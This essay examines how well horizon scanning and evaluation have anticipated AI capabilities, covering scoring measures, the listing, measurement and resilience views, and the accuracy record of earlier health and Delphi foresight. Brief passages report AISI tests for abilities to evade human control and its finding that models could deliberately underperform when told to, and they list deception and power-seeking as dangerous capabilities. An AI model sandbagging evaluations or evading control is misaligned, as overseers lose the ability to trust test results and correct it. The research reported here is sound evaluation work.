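# How well horizon scanning has anticipated AI capabilities before release

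## What horizon scanning is and how its record can be scored

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Scanners usually publish a list of these developments, briefly describing each one and explaining why a government or company should care. Civil servants, parliamentary offices, research institutes and consultancies run scans on subjects from invasive species to quantum computing. Governments, think tanks and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly tried to list what AI would soon be able to do and how people would use it, before the systems existed or before anyone outside the developer could use them. Many of those lists are now old enough to check against events.

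Official definitions of horizon scanning differ, so counting what a scan missed requires knowing what the scanners were looking for. The Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, takes the British definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, which describes horizon scanning as a systematic examination of information to find threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the Parliamentary term. The European Commission's definition, which Cuhls (2020) reproduces in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, is looser. It allows short horizons as well as long ones, and it includes trends, persistent problems and "wild cards" (improbable events with severe consequences). An item due to arrive next year is therefore within the scope of a Commission scan but not a British one.

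### How scanners make a list

The organisers of a scan first decide how broad a field to cover, how far ahead to look, who will take part and who will use the result. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes how a US Forest Service team tried to scan "natural resources and the environment", found the subject too broad, and narrowed it to forests.

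Horizon scanning can be exploratory or issue-centred. Exploratory scanning looks for the first signals of something new, such as an early scientific paper on a technology that could have large effects. Issue-centred scanning starts from an already identified issue and collects further signals that confirm or undermine it. Practitioners use the term "weak signals" for observations that look like noise on their own but may turn out to be part of a pattern.

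People can gather signals by reading journals and news, going to conferences and asking colleagues. This can turn up unpublished work and things they had no search terms for, but it is slow and reflects their biases. Software covers far more text, but most automated methods depend on keywords, and choosing keywords takes some idea of what one is looking for. Software also cannot reach material that its owners keep private for commercial or political reasons. This is a large gap for AI, because much of the best evidence about a model before its release is held by the company that built it.

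Horizon scanners now use AI for much of this work. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* draws on a survey of 167 practitioners, and the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025) reports that between 60% and 69% of them use AI for tasks such as scanning and clustering signals. Respondents rated it good at gathering and summarising information but incapable of judgement.

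Next comes sorting. Scanners tag each signal by relevance, credibility, source and sector, and group the related ones into a long list of issues. Experts then rank the list, often with some version of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The annual global conservation scan, which Wintle and colleagues describe in detail, is a formal example:

- About 25 experts read widely for several months. Each submits two to five issues anonymously.
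- Everyone scores every issue on a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact.
- The facilitator keeps perhaps twice as many issues as the final list needs and gives each participant about five to investigate. These usually lie outside the participant's own specialism, in the hope of fewer preconceptions.
- The group meets, discusses each issue without knowing who proposed it, and scores again individually.
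- The top 15 appear in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*.

Generally, around 10–30% of a scan's initial items reach the final list. Wintle and colleagues report from experience that participants drift towards issues that are important but already well known, even when organisers ask for novel ones. One remedy is to ask participants whether they had already heard of each issue, and to drop the familiar ones.

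The UK Government Office for Science scans technology every week, according to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025). Its staff read journals, white papers and selected social media, shortlist signals by potential impact and policy relevance, and share the shortlist with a wider group of analysts. Some findings reach senior policymakers in an early warning brief. Much of such a unit's output is never published as a list, which limits what outsiders can score.

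### Who scans, and who checks

*Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (OECD, 2026) reviews 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. The scanners range from government units to international initiatives, and their methods now include AI analysis of large bodies of text and data. *Scan of scans* describes how Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, contributed to the review by collecting 64 openly available technology scans from the same years. National practice varies a good deal. Japan's science policy institute has sent questionnaires on weak signals to a network of about 1,700 experts, while the German research ministry built a dashboard that tracks publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital across more than 90 technologies.

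The review's abstract mentions the difficulty of interpreting early signals and a need for robust standards, but it does not report whether any exercise returned to an earlier list to check what had come of it. Wintle and colleagues write that evaluating scans is hard and rarely attempted, and that the issues scans failed to list still need study. They describe one such evaluation, a review of the first conservation scan about a decade later, which judged that five of the scan's 15 topics had clearly grown in importance and three had not emerged.

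In *Looking back from the horizon*, the consultancy Firetail rechecked two of its own scans, from 2014 and 2015, and called foresight without such reviews "a trade with no feedback". The review is poor evidence of accuracy because Firetail picked six signals from its own report and graded them itself. Its list of errors is more useful, because it shows how a signal can be right about the trend or direction of a change but wrong about its pace or scale.

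### Forecasts, scenarios and tests

A forecast is a statement that a defined event will happen by a stated date, with a probability. Suppose somebody had written in 2014: "A computer program will beat a world-class professional at the board game Go by the end of 2016; probability 30%." That is a forecast. A scan of the same year might have carried the line "game-playing AI is advancing quickly", which has no date, no probability and no defined event. (British officials use the word differently. In the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), forecasting mostly means projecting historical trends forward with a model.)

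A scenario describes a plausible future so planners can test policies against it. The usual method crosses two uncertainties and describes the four worlds that result. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four scenarios for AI. Because the four are alternatives, scoring three of them as false alarms would make no sense.

Cuhls places scanning at the start of a longer process. Scanners collect information, then other people make sense of it, choose priorities and act. Scenario-building is part of this later work. A scan can therefore be done well and still change nothing, so a score for its list doesn't measure how well the government that received it responded.

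Horizon scanning also differs from testing a finished model, in which evaluators give the model a set of tasks and record what it does. Because the model already exists, the warning comes at most a few weeks or months before release, and sometimes after it. Evaluators still need lists of what to look for, because they can only test for things they have thought of.

### Capability, use and harm

An entry about AI can predict a capability, a use or a harm. A capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A use is what people do with the system once they have it. A harm is the damage that follows.

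An invented entry from March 2019 might read, "Language models will write fluent text on demand, and propagandists will be the main people to use them." When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the prediction about fluent text was plainly right. The prediction about propagandists was wrong, because millions of people took up ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. The OECD cites ChatGPT as an example of how fast a technology can change the way people work, communicate and find information. A school that had planned around the 2019 entry would have had no warning that students would use language models for homework. If the entry had also predicted that machine-written propaganda would swing a national election, scoring that prediction would require evidence about voters, which the model's fluency and number of users don't provide.

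A single score for the whole entry would hide all this. An evaluator could also easily be too generous, because the capability is usually the simplest part to confirm and they may judge the whole entry by it.

### The measures

A hit is a development that was on the scan's list and arrived. A miss is one that arrived but was not on the list. A false alarm is one that was on the list but did not arrive within the stated period.

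Suppose a scan lists 20 items for the next five years. Twelve arrive. So do six developments that the scan left out.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Not listed | 6 misses | unknown |

Sensitivity is the share of actual developments that the scan had listed, here 12/18 (67%). Positive predictive value is the share of listed items that turned out to be real, here 12/20 (60%). Scanners can raise one and lower the other by changing how many items they list, so either figure alone is weak evidence of skill. If this scan had listed 20 more rumours, including four of the six developments it missed, sensitivity would have risen to 16/18 (89%) and positive predictive value would have fallen to 16/40 (40%).

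Specificity is the share of unrealized developments that the scan correctly left out. Calculating it requires filling the empty cell in the table with the number of developments that the scan left out and that never happened, which nobody can count for an open-ended list. If that number is *N*, specificity is *N*/(*N* + 8). An evaluator who thinks of eight such developments gets 50%, and one who thinks of 792 gets 99%, even though the scan's list is the same in both cases.

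Sensitivity has a milder form of the same problem, since the six misses are only the six that somebody found. It also depends on how narrowly the items are defined. Wintle and colleagues contrast "increase in hydropower" with the much narrower issue of how hydropower breaks up habitats in the Andean Amazon. A list of broad items will match more later developments than a list of narrow ones, even if the people who chose them were no more perceptive. Scope matters too, because if the organisers had deliberately excluded familiar topics, it would be unfair to count a familiar topic that later grew in importance as a miss.

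Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event it warned of. The invented entry of March 2019, for example, gave 44 months' notice of ChatGPT's release. A remark too general for anyone to act on does not count as a usable warning. Lead time also depends on which event is chosen, because a warning may come years before a harm but only days before the release of the system that made the harm possible.

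An item in a horizon scan counts as a false alarm if it has not happened by the end of the period the scan covers. *Horizon Scan 2024*, published in October 2024 by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, covers the following five years, so none of its items can count as a false alarm before October 2029. An item that happens a year after the deadline still counts as a false alarm, even though the scanners had the direction right, so errors of timing are best recorded separately from errors of substance.

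The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the 30% forecast above scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a common baseline for forecasting with no information.

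A low Brier score can mislead. If only 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time averages about 0.05 without showing which events are more likely. Brier scores can be compared fairly only between people who answered the same questions, and a scan that doesn't give probabilities can't be scored this way.

Some practitioners would object to most of this arithmetic. Firetail argues that weak signals are not forecasts, and the OECD accepts that many of them will never materialise. This is a good reason not to penalise each false alarm, since scanners whose weak signals all came true would probably have been too cautious. It is a much weaker reason not to count misses, because Wintle and colleagues say the purpose of scanning is to minimise surprise, and a miss is a surprise. They also say scanners should ideally choose items by less subjective criteria,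 such as the likelihood of an event within a given time, and others can check that judgement.

### Three traps in scoring

Vague wording is the most common problem in scoring horizon scans. For example, no outcome could prove "AI will increasingly affect cyber security" wrong. The template in the Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024) asks scanners to rate an item's impact and certainty from 1 to 5 and to give a rough time horizon, such as the next five years or "10+ years". Those ratings help an official decide what to read first, but a certainty of 4 is not a probability, and "10+ years" has no end date. Firetail had this problem when it reviewed its old reports years later, because it had to reconstruct the direction each signal implied when it already knew the outcome.

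Scorers can guard against this by writing down what would count as success and failure before looking at what happened, and by setting aside any item for which nobody can fairly do so. Setting items aside can change the result a lot. If five of the twelve hits in the invented scan were too vague to be proved wrong, removing them would leave seven hits among 15 scorable items, and positive predictive value would drop from 60% to 47%.

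A score can also wrongly credit a scan with predicting something that was already under way when the scanners listed it. Such items are common because scans drift towards familiar issues, and issue-centred scanning collects them on purpose. The risk is greater with AI because a careful expert ranking takes months, and a laboratory may demonstrate a capability between the first round of scoring and publication. Comparing the date of the first public demonstration with the date of the list catches most cases. These items can still be useful to readers. When researchers asked 12 conservation organisations in 2010 about the topics on the first conservation scan, most had not heard of microplastics, which were already in the sea. The scan deserves credit for informing those organisations, but not for prediction.

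The last problem with scoring is that a warning can prevent what it predicts. Wintle and colleagues describe a case from animal health in which an Australian scanning system found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. Australia responded by requiring decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. If a list had included the prediction "oyster herpes will reach Australia on second-hand equipment", and the new rule had then kept the virus out, the prediction would count as a false alarm in a simple tally.

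The same reasoning can excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence. The oyster case has a named decision, a way that decision would block the disease, and a link from the warning to the decision. A claim that warnings prevented some AI harm should have the same three kinds of evidence. The claim is stronger still if the harm occurred in a place where people ignored the warning.

### Registries

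A pre-deployment registry is an official record in which developers must list certain AI systems, along with specified facts about them, before deploying them. The trigger is the condition that requires an entry, such as training the system with more than a set amount of computing power.

Someone has to write a registry's trigger in advance, so the registry will miss whatever they left off the list they had in mind. Its one advantage over an open-ended scan is that the pool is finite if officials also know how many systems fell below the trigger, so they can fill in the fourth cell of the table.

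If 1,000 new systems appeared in a year and ten were dangerous, the registry's trigger might flag nine of the ten, along with 50 harmless ones. Its sensitivity would be 90% and its specificity 95% (940/990). Despite these high figures, only nine of the 59 flagged systems would be dangerous, a positive predictive value of 15%, because harmless systems outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to one. Officials would have to examine about six or seven systems for each dangerous one they found.

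## Three views on whether dangerous AI can be listed in advance

Officials can write a good trigger for a registry only if they know what would make a system dangerous before anyone has built it. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much anyone can know that early. Some hold a listing view, that scanners can name the dangers in advance because people misuse technology for familiar reasons and new capabilities grow out of research that outsiders can follow. Others hold a measurement view, that scanners can name the kinds of danger but can't predict when each will appear or how severe it will be, so regulators should rely on tests and on trends in the results. A third group holds a resilience view, that nobody can usefully list what people might do with a general-purpose technology, so governments should focus on withstanding harm and responding quickly.

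The camps overlap. Evaluators also work from lists of dangers, and the best-known advocates of resilience also want early warning systems. They disagree mostly about which of these activities deserves the funding, and whether a government should ever restrict a system based only on a predicted harm.

### The listing view

People who think dangerous AI can be listed in advance start from motives. Terrorists, fraudsters and armies had their aims long before AI, and a new tool changes what they can do far more than what they want. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, list biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems themselves as forms of misuse. In all of these, they argue, AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts. A scanner can therefore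 go through existing crimes and forms of attack, identify those held back by a shortage of skill or labour, and check whether AI is about to make up the shortage.

Grey and Segerie also expect the trends that produced useful abilities to produce dangerous ones. A model that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. The dangerous capabilities they list include deception, power-seeking, autonomous replication and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances). Their list also covers misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended, and systemic risks such as mass unemployment, which build up as societies come to depend on AI. They tie these entries to behaviour that researchers have observed in current systems, so most of the list is extrapolation.

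Grey and Segerie also have a reason to list dangers that may never arrive. They class a risk as existential if humanity could never recover from it. Waiting to see which harms turn up may be a tolerable policy for biased hiring software, but it would fail for existential risks such as extinction because nobody could learn from the mistake.

Government practitioners make more modest claims for foresight. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, tells civil servants that foresight helps them spot trends and surprises earlier, "giving us more time to respond". *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the office's article on its approach to AI for the trade body techUK, defines a "technology surprise" as a disruptive and unexpected development. It may come from a breakthrough, a new application or sudden adoption of an existing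 technology, or several technologies converging. The office follows up the more interesting signals from its scanning with quick assessments. After generative AI took off, for instance, it consulted more than 40 experts to find out how much of the excitement about AI in robotics had a sound engineering basis.

The article acknowledges that scanning is limited because something may happen that no one could have predicted, and it counts the release of ChatGPT as a technology surprise. It describes the signals about AI and robotics since late 2022 as "numerous and clear". But those signals came after the surprise, so they are evidence that the office can follow a boom, which is much easier than predicting one.

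In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys methods for thinking about where AI may go. He writes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, and that the history of the field shows how badly people guess which tasks will be easy for machines. Predictions by experts in a single discipline tend to fare poorly because the experts have biases and partial perspectives, trends are nonlinear, and feedback is hidden. Avin has more hope for groups that mix disciplines, such as the workshop behind a well-known 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and most of all for realistic scenario exercises and role-plays. He still thinks foresight is useful because it widens the range of futures people have considered, which leads to fewer surprises.

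By Avin's standard, a list succeeds if it names the danger in time for somebody to prepare, even if it gives no date. Sensitivity therefore matters most, and it is easy to increase by making the list longer. Grey and Segerie mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit neatly into one category. A list of that size would miss little, but no ministry could prepare for everything on it. They also concede that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, before safety measures can catch up. A scanner could therefore name every danger correctly and still give the people responsible too little time.

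### The measurement view

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, is an early statement of the measurement view. It addresses a puzzle that developers already knew from experience, which is that a large model's overall performance is easy to predict but its particular abilities are not.

Ganguli and colleagues use "overall performance" to mean the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a very broad body of data, such as text from the internet. Loss falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and model size together. The relation is a power law, which in its simplest form is *L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is loss, *C* is computing power, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power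 would cut the loss by about 11%. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore estimate what a lower loss will cost before they spend the money, and Ganguli and colleagues think this is a large part of why so many companies build such models.

A model's loss, its average prediction error, can't be used to predict what the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right, the 13 billion version got 8%, and the 175 billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280 billion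 version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average temperature is far easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average hardly moves.

This directly challenges the listing view, because a horizon scanner who had studied only the smaller models would have had no reason to list arithmetic. But part of the jump may come from how the test is scored. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy on single digits rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. Marking digit by digit might have shown steady progress and given some warning, but only to an evaluator who already knew to test addition.

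Ganguli and colleagues argue that often nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose model can do, because people can give it any input. One company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, AI Dungeon, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. To show how an ability could go unnoticed, the researchers tested language models on predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers think no one should use them for it. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts had used.

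The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When a defendant's description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a stronger racial bias than that of COMPAS, whose ratio was 1.92. Accuracy rose with model size, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can acquire a harmful ability its developer never thought to look for than that abilities appear in sudden jumps, for which it is weak evidence.

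Evaluators have since built institutions around this idea. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It tests for a short list of kinds of danger: skills in cyber security, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, and abilities that would help a system evade human control. The tests also measure how capable the best systems are in each area and how fast they are improving, which a list cannot show. For example, models went from almost never completing hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to completing over 40% of them by mid-2025. AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

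The report also explains why a test can underestimate what a model can do. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on a particular task), and it does not always build special software around them. On one programming benchmark in late 2024, the best software of this kind raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the model alone. A system can therefore become more dangerous after release without its developer changing anything. AISI also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to, which raises the question of whether a future model might do so unasked.

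Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are advancing fast and getting harder to measure. Trends can also change. AISI's 2025 report put an upper bound of roughly eight months on the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. AISI has since found that the doubling has sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. Over 16 months, doubling every eight months gives a fourfold increase, while doubling every four months gives a sixteenfold one. Regulators who rely on trends will be late whenever progress speeds up, which is when delay does the most harm.

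### The resilience view

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind the resilience view in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can easily change the technology's course but cannot tell what harm it will do. Later the harm is obvious, but companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British Royal Commission in the 1900s that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to look for signs that they had been wrong.

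Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument against basing AI policy on the probability of a catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a sound probability estimate requires either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model of the process, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so the published estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and it may even increase the risk. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

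Narayanan and Kapoor take their alternative, resilience, from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, and liability applies afterward. Resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm and keep working, combines the two, because governments prepare in advance for damage they cannot specify. Marchant and Stevens thought risk analysis and precaution suited AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Their own proposals include stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, duties to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for defenders. They call most of these "no regret" policies, which would help however AI turns out.

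The two were more explicit about prediction in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They consider technical progress more predictable than its social effects, because these depend on what people do with the technology. Their example is the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a year-by-year account of what AI would look like by 2026. They judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but think he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that AI companions, and the delusions some users develop in long conversations with agreeable chatbots, took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Companions were a significant omission, since 33% of British respondents in a representative survey by AISI had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous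 year.

People who accept that AI is unpredictable disagree about how governments should respond. The writer Derek Thompson argued that if even developers do not know what risks their models carry, a government may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reply that such powers would have serious downsides and gain little time. Countries could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best.

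Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences that work wherever a threat comes from. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen their orders whether or not the customer used AI. In cyber security, automatic tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders made these tools part of their defence, helped by having better access than attackers to the systems they were protecting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions like this were painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies are poorly defended today.

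By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made resilience a founding principle of a new research organisation, STABL (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply the idea to critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

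The argument has two weaknesses as a case against lists. Screening DNA orders requires someone to have thought of engineered pathogens first, so resilience needs a list too, though perhaps a shorter one. Slow adoption by organisations also doesn't protect against an attacker, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, does not have to wait for anyone to adopt anything. Collingridge's dilemma is also a problem for their argument. If governments wait until a harm is plain, they have to deal with it when the technology is hardest to change, and money for resilience helps only if they have already spent it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's efforts so far underwhelming.

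### Four questions that divide them

If the listing view is right, the serious harms of recent years should match specific entries on older lists, and the misses should be minor. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect large misses, mainly in how ordinary people use AI, and many false alarms. The comparison has to account for severity as well as the number of matches, because a list can name nine small harms and miss the one that hurt the most people. If old lists named the worst harms precisely and years ahead, holders of the resilience view would have reason to change their minds. If most of the damage came from uses that no list mentioned, Grey and Segerie would have to explain what purpose their categories serve.

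Ganguli and colleagues would expect scanners to predict the kind of danger correctly but get the date wrong. The pattern of these errors matters more than their average size. If scanners nearly always expect things too late, and by a similar margin, officials can move every date earlier, and a dated list becomes useful. If the errors scatter in both directions, no correction will help, and regulators would do better to wait for test results. Timing errors could also weaken the measurement view, because there would be little reason to prefer evaluators' trend lines to experts' guesses if the trend lines missed by as much.

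It is unclear whether developers predict capabilities better than outsiders do. They have the models months before anyone else, along with results from training runs that they never publish. But Ganguli and colleagues, who were themselves developers, wrote that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training it. The best evidence would come from comparing predictions that developers wrote down before training or release with outsiders' predictions about the same models. Accurate predictions from developers would strengthen the case for making companies disclose what they expect. If developers were as surprised as everyone else, disclosure would mostly reveal test results sooner.

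Outsiders have trouble checking any of this, and even access to a developer's records does not always give them a clear view of what is coming. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

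A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Four months may be enough to fix a flaw in a web browser, but a hospital could not replace its computer systems in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before deployment, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, so they differ from supporters of such testing mainly over how much time it provides and what else governments should fund. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. A registry that asks for an entry just before deployment would record those risks too late.

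The relevant evidence is four dates for each dangerous system: when its developer first had the capability, when anyone outside knew, when people could use it, and when the first harm occurred. Long gaps between these dates would favour flags and registries if defenders used the time. If the gaps were short, or if defenders had months of warning and did nothing, the money would be better spent on resilience.

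## How often technology foresight succeeded before AI

A horizon scan of AI that got 60% of its items right could be impressive or poor, depending on how accurate such scans usually are. Scanners and forecasters in medicine, defence, conservation and general technology have made lists since the 1960s, and a few researchers have later scored them. The success rates they report range from 10% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they scored the lists, so any comparison with an AI list has to account for the scoring methods.

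### A warning system scored like a medical test

The most complete assessment of accuracy comes from British health care. The National Horizon Scanning Centre at the University of Birmingham told the health service about significant new technologies up to three years before launch. It covered drugs that were in phase II or III trials (the middle and late stages of testing in patients) or waiting for launch, and devices close to reaching the market (Cook, 2006, *Horizon scanning for new & emerging health technologies*). In 2004 Sue Simpson and colleagues, several of them from the centre, published *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, which evaluated the centre's predictions as if they were diagnostic test results. The study compared the centre's predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with experts' opinions, three to five years later, on which ones had.

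The centre's predictions had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 73%. Their positive predictive value was only 14%, so about six in seven of the technologies the centre flagged never had the predicted impact. Their negative predictive value was 98%, meaning that 98% of the technologies it dismissed had little impact.

These figures rest on very few important technologies. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 36% to 92%, matches five hits out of seven, and the other percentages fit a pool of roughly 120 candidates. Dismissing all 120 would have given a negative predictive value of about 94%, so the centre's 98% is a small improvement. Its positive predictive value of 14% is a larger improvement, because flagging candidates at random would have given about 6%.

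Simpson and colleagues could calculate specificity because the centre worked from a closed list. New drugs go through trials before they reach the market, so the centre could assess each candidate and record the ones it rejected. The rejected candidates that came to nothing are the true negatives, which an open-ended scan doesn't record. But the list left out any drugs the centre had overlooked, so Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, checked the centre against databases of new drugs kept by its users and foreign collaborators.

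Simpson and colleagues worried that expert opinion is an imperfect standard of truth, and that a good warning may look like a false alarm if it helps the health service control a technology's spread.

*Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) found only two studies that had evaluated the accuracy of forecasts for selected health technologies. In one, oncologists judged which new cancer drugs would matter over five years. They were good at recognising drugs that would have little impact but missed 37% of those that needed guidance. The other study found that five of 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery, were inaccurate.

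Spain's scanning network for devices, tests and other non-drug technologies has since reviewed its own results. It identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of those that came from the network's main sources. Of these, 31% later received a full official assessment, in each case three years after the scan had picked them up. An official assessment shows that a health system took an interest in a technology, but it is weaker evidence that the technology changed anything for patients.

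### Delphi surveys and their optimism

Many technology forecasters use the Delphi method. Doos and colleagues found it in five of the 15 health studies they reviewed. According to Cuhls's history of Japanese foresight, the method's inventors designed it to assess science and technology, and especially to estimate when something would happen. The organisers send a panel of experts a list of topics, such as "development of an HIV vaccine". Each expert answers alone, rating each topic's importance and giving the year they expect it to happen. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and ask the same questions again.

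Suppose a quarter of the panel expects the vaccine by 2030, half by 2035 and three quarters by 2045. An expert who answered 2060 sees that most colleagues disagree, and can revise the estimate or keep it. After two or more rounds, the organisers publish the median, perhaps 2036 in this case. Answers stay anonymous so that participants don't defer to well-known experts. In the UK government's *Drivers of technological needs project*, for example, participants could know who else was on the panel but not what each of them had said.

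Repeating a survey reliably brings experts closer to agreement, but their forecasts may still be wrong. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the rounds of a Japanese survey and found that opinions converged, particularly on dates. For about a fifth of the topics, the expected date was also two or three years later in the second round, so some experts evidently thought their first answers were too optimistic.

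Japan has run such surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking 30 years ahead, and has gone back to check them. Twelve expert panels sorted the topics of the first five surveys into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey at the same age, roughly 20 years on:

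| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the topics rather than a loss of skill. The later surveys contained far fewer topics that experts expected within a short time (last column), and Yokoo found that topics with early dates were the most likely to come true. The later surveys also contained more topics about widespread adoption, which the institute considers hard to judge and likely to be rated "partly realised".

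The panels did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived. The 70% therefore includes things that came many years late. For example, the 1971 panel expected a worldwide reservation network for transport and hotels by 1980, and this counts as a success because it anticipated what people now do on the internet.

Panels expected some advances much too early. Every survey included a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body, and each new survey gave a later date for it. The 1992 panel expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and space.

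The estimates in the 1994 Delphi survey for the UK's Technology Foresight Programme were also too optimistic, according to a 2009 paper by Brandes that compared them with events. The survey asked experts about developments up to 2015, so Brandes could check only what they had expected by 2009. Specialists may be the most prone to overoptimism. Doos and colleagues cite an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology.

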